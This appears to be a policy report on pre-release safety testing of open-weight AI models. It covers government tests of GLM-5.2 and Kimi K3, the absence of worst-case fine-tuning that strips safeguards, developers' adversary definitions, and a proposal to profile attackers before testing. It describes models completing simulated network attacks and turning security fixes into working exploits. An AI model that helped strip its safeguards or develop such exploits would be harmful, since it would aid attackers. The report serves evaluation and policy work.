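None of these measurements shows what a determined attacker could get out of an open model. AISI did not try to improve the models' performance and thinks it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. If an open model is six months behind closed models before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raises its score by as much as closed models gain in two months, defenders have four months to prepare instead of six.

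Even six months is short for some defences. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. If open models lag by 4–7 months, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI warns that open models may not repeat these jumps on the same schedule, so this is only a planning estimate. Epoch AI has also reported that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders need to use the warning time to deliver fixes faster as well as to find more flaws.

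Biological risk raises a similar problem. As Zhang recounts, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If open models reach a similar level within months, their developers may be no better able to rule this out and, unlike Anthropic, will not be able to restrict access after release.

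### Tests of open-weight models from 2026

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is unusually detailed but did not include fine-tuning. CAISI says it did not test a version of the model with its own safeguards removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound. In its capability tests, it switched off the external filters on the closed American models.

In cybersecurity, removing GLM-5.2's refusals would probably have changed little, because the model refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to check its safeguards. Further training in cybersecurity could have changed much more, as GLM-5.3 suggests. The gap in the evaluation is more serious in biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The model answered more of these questions than the American models did. The results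 do not indicate how useful a fine-tuned version would be to someone trying to cause harm.

CAISI also notes that Z.ai reported no results on cyber or safeguards benchmarks for GLM-5.2. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights by two weeks for safety evaluations, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* links the delay to the model's greater skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Two weeks could be enough to repeat an existing test on a model that has already been fine-tuned, but it is very little time to develop a worst-case fine-tuned model.

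UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were public (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their report on 23 July. They do not mention testing a fine-tuned version, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

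On average, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In ExploitBench, it never ran code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

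Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, covers chemical, biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Meta has also begun publishing longer safety reports, including one for its closed model Muse Spark. It says these reports will explain its deployment decisions and the limits of its tests.

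It is unclear whether Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Xiaomi fine-tuned their 2026 models as an attacker would before publishing the weights, and the government tests can't supply the missing information.

### What company frameworks and governments ask

Many developers have frontier safety policies, which commit them to particular safeguards if a model crosses a stated capability threshold. Zhang examined the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of people who might misuse a model. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi were not among the twelve. The table summarises four of the policies.

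| Policy | Adversaries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Adversaries for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts | People acting alone; professional hackers |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; moderately resourced teams with expert support | None described |
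| Meta, April 2026 | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | Described only by comparison with the work of human expert teams |

Evaluators must interpret terms such as "well-resourced" for themselves. The software company Magic describes a more specific adversary, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no adversary in either area.

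Some policies specify how hard evaluators should try. OpenAI's policy aims to approximate the high end of what threat actors could elicit, given the access they are likely to have. Meta's policy calls for testing against competent, motivated adversaries suited to the way the company deploys the model, taking into account the adversaries' money, computing power and laboratories. Taken literally, both policies should require fine-tuning tests before an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model. The policies are voluntary, though, and Zhang notes that their effectiveness is largely untested.

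Laws have so far focused on disclosure. California requires frontier developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's AI Act requires documentation and transparency. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues linked to the EU's code of practice would give outside evaluators at least 20 business days of access. Moonshot's original plan left seven business days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, so evaluators would have needed access well before the launch to get 20 before the weights came out.

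The United States has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open-source ones. Government bodies in Britain and America have recognised that restricting a release is one of the strongest safeguards, but according to Zhang, they have no clear mechanism for deciding when to do so.

### Describing the attacker before the test

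In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes that developers describe each potential attacker before they test a model. Medical researchers similarly commit to an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't adjust it to suit the results. The description would cover six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each would have several levels, so that developers who write "well-resourced" would have to mean the same thing.

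The number of attempts an attacker can afford can change the conclusion of a test. Suppose that Kimi K3 has a 10% chance of completing the simulated network attack on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. An attacker who can afford five attempts has a 41% chance of at least one success, while one who can afford 100 is almost certain to succeed. At the estimated price of GLM-5.2, about $46 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost about $4,600. That is within the budget of up to $10,000 that the research organisation RAND assigns to a lone professional working for a few weeks. The calculation assumes that failed attempts go unnoticed.

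Profiles would make tests easier to compare and would reveal when a developer had considered only unskilled users. They would not show that the developer's training was as good as the attacker's. Zhang's proposal has not been tested, so it is unknown whether its levels would work in a real release decision. A profile describes attackers at one moment, so developers of open-weight models should write a second one for an attacker two years after release and use it to set the safety margin.
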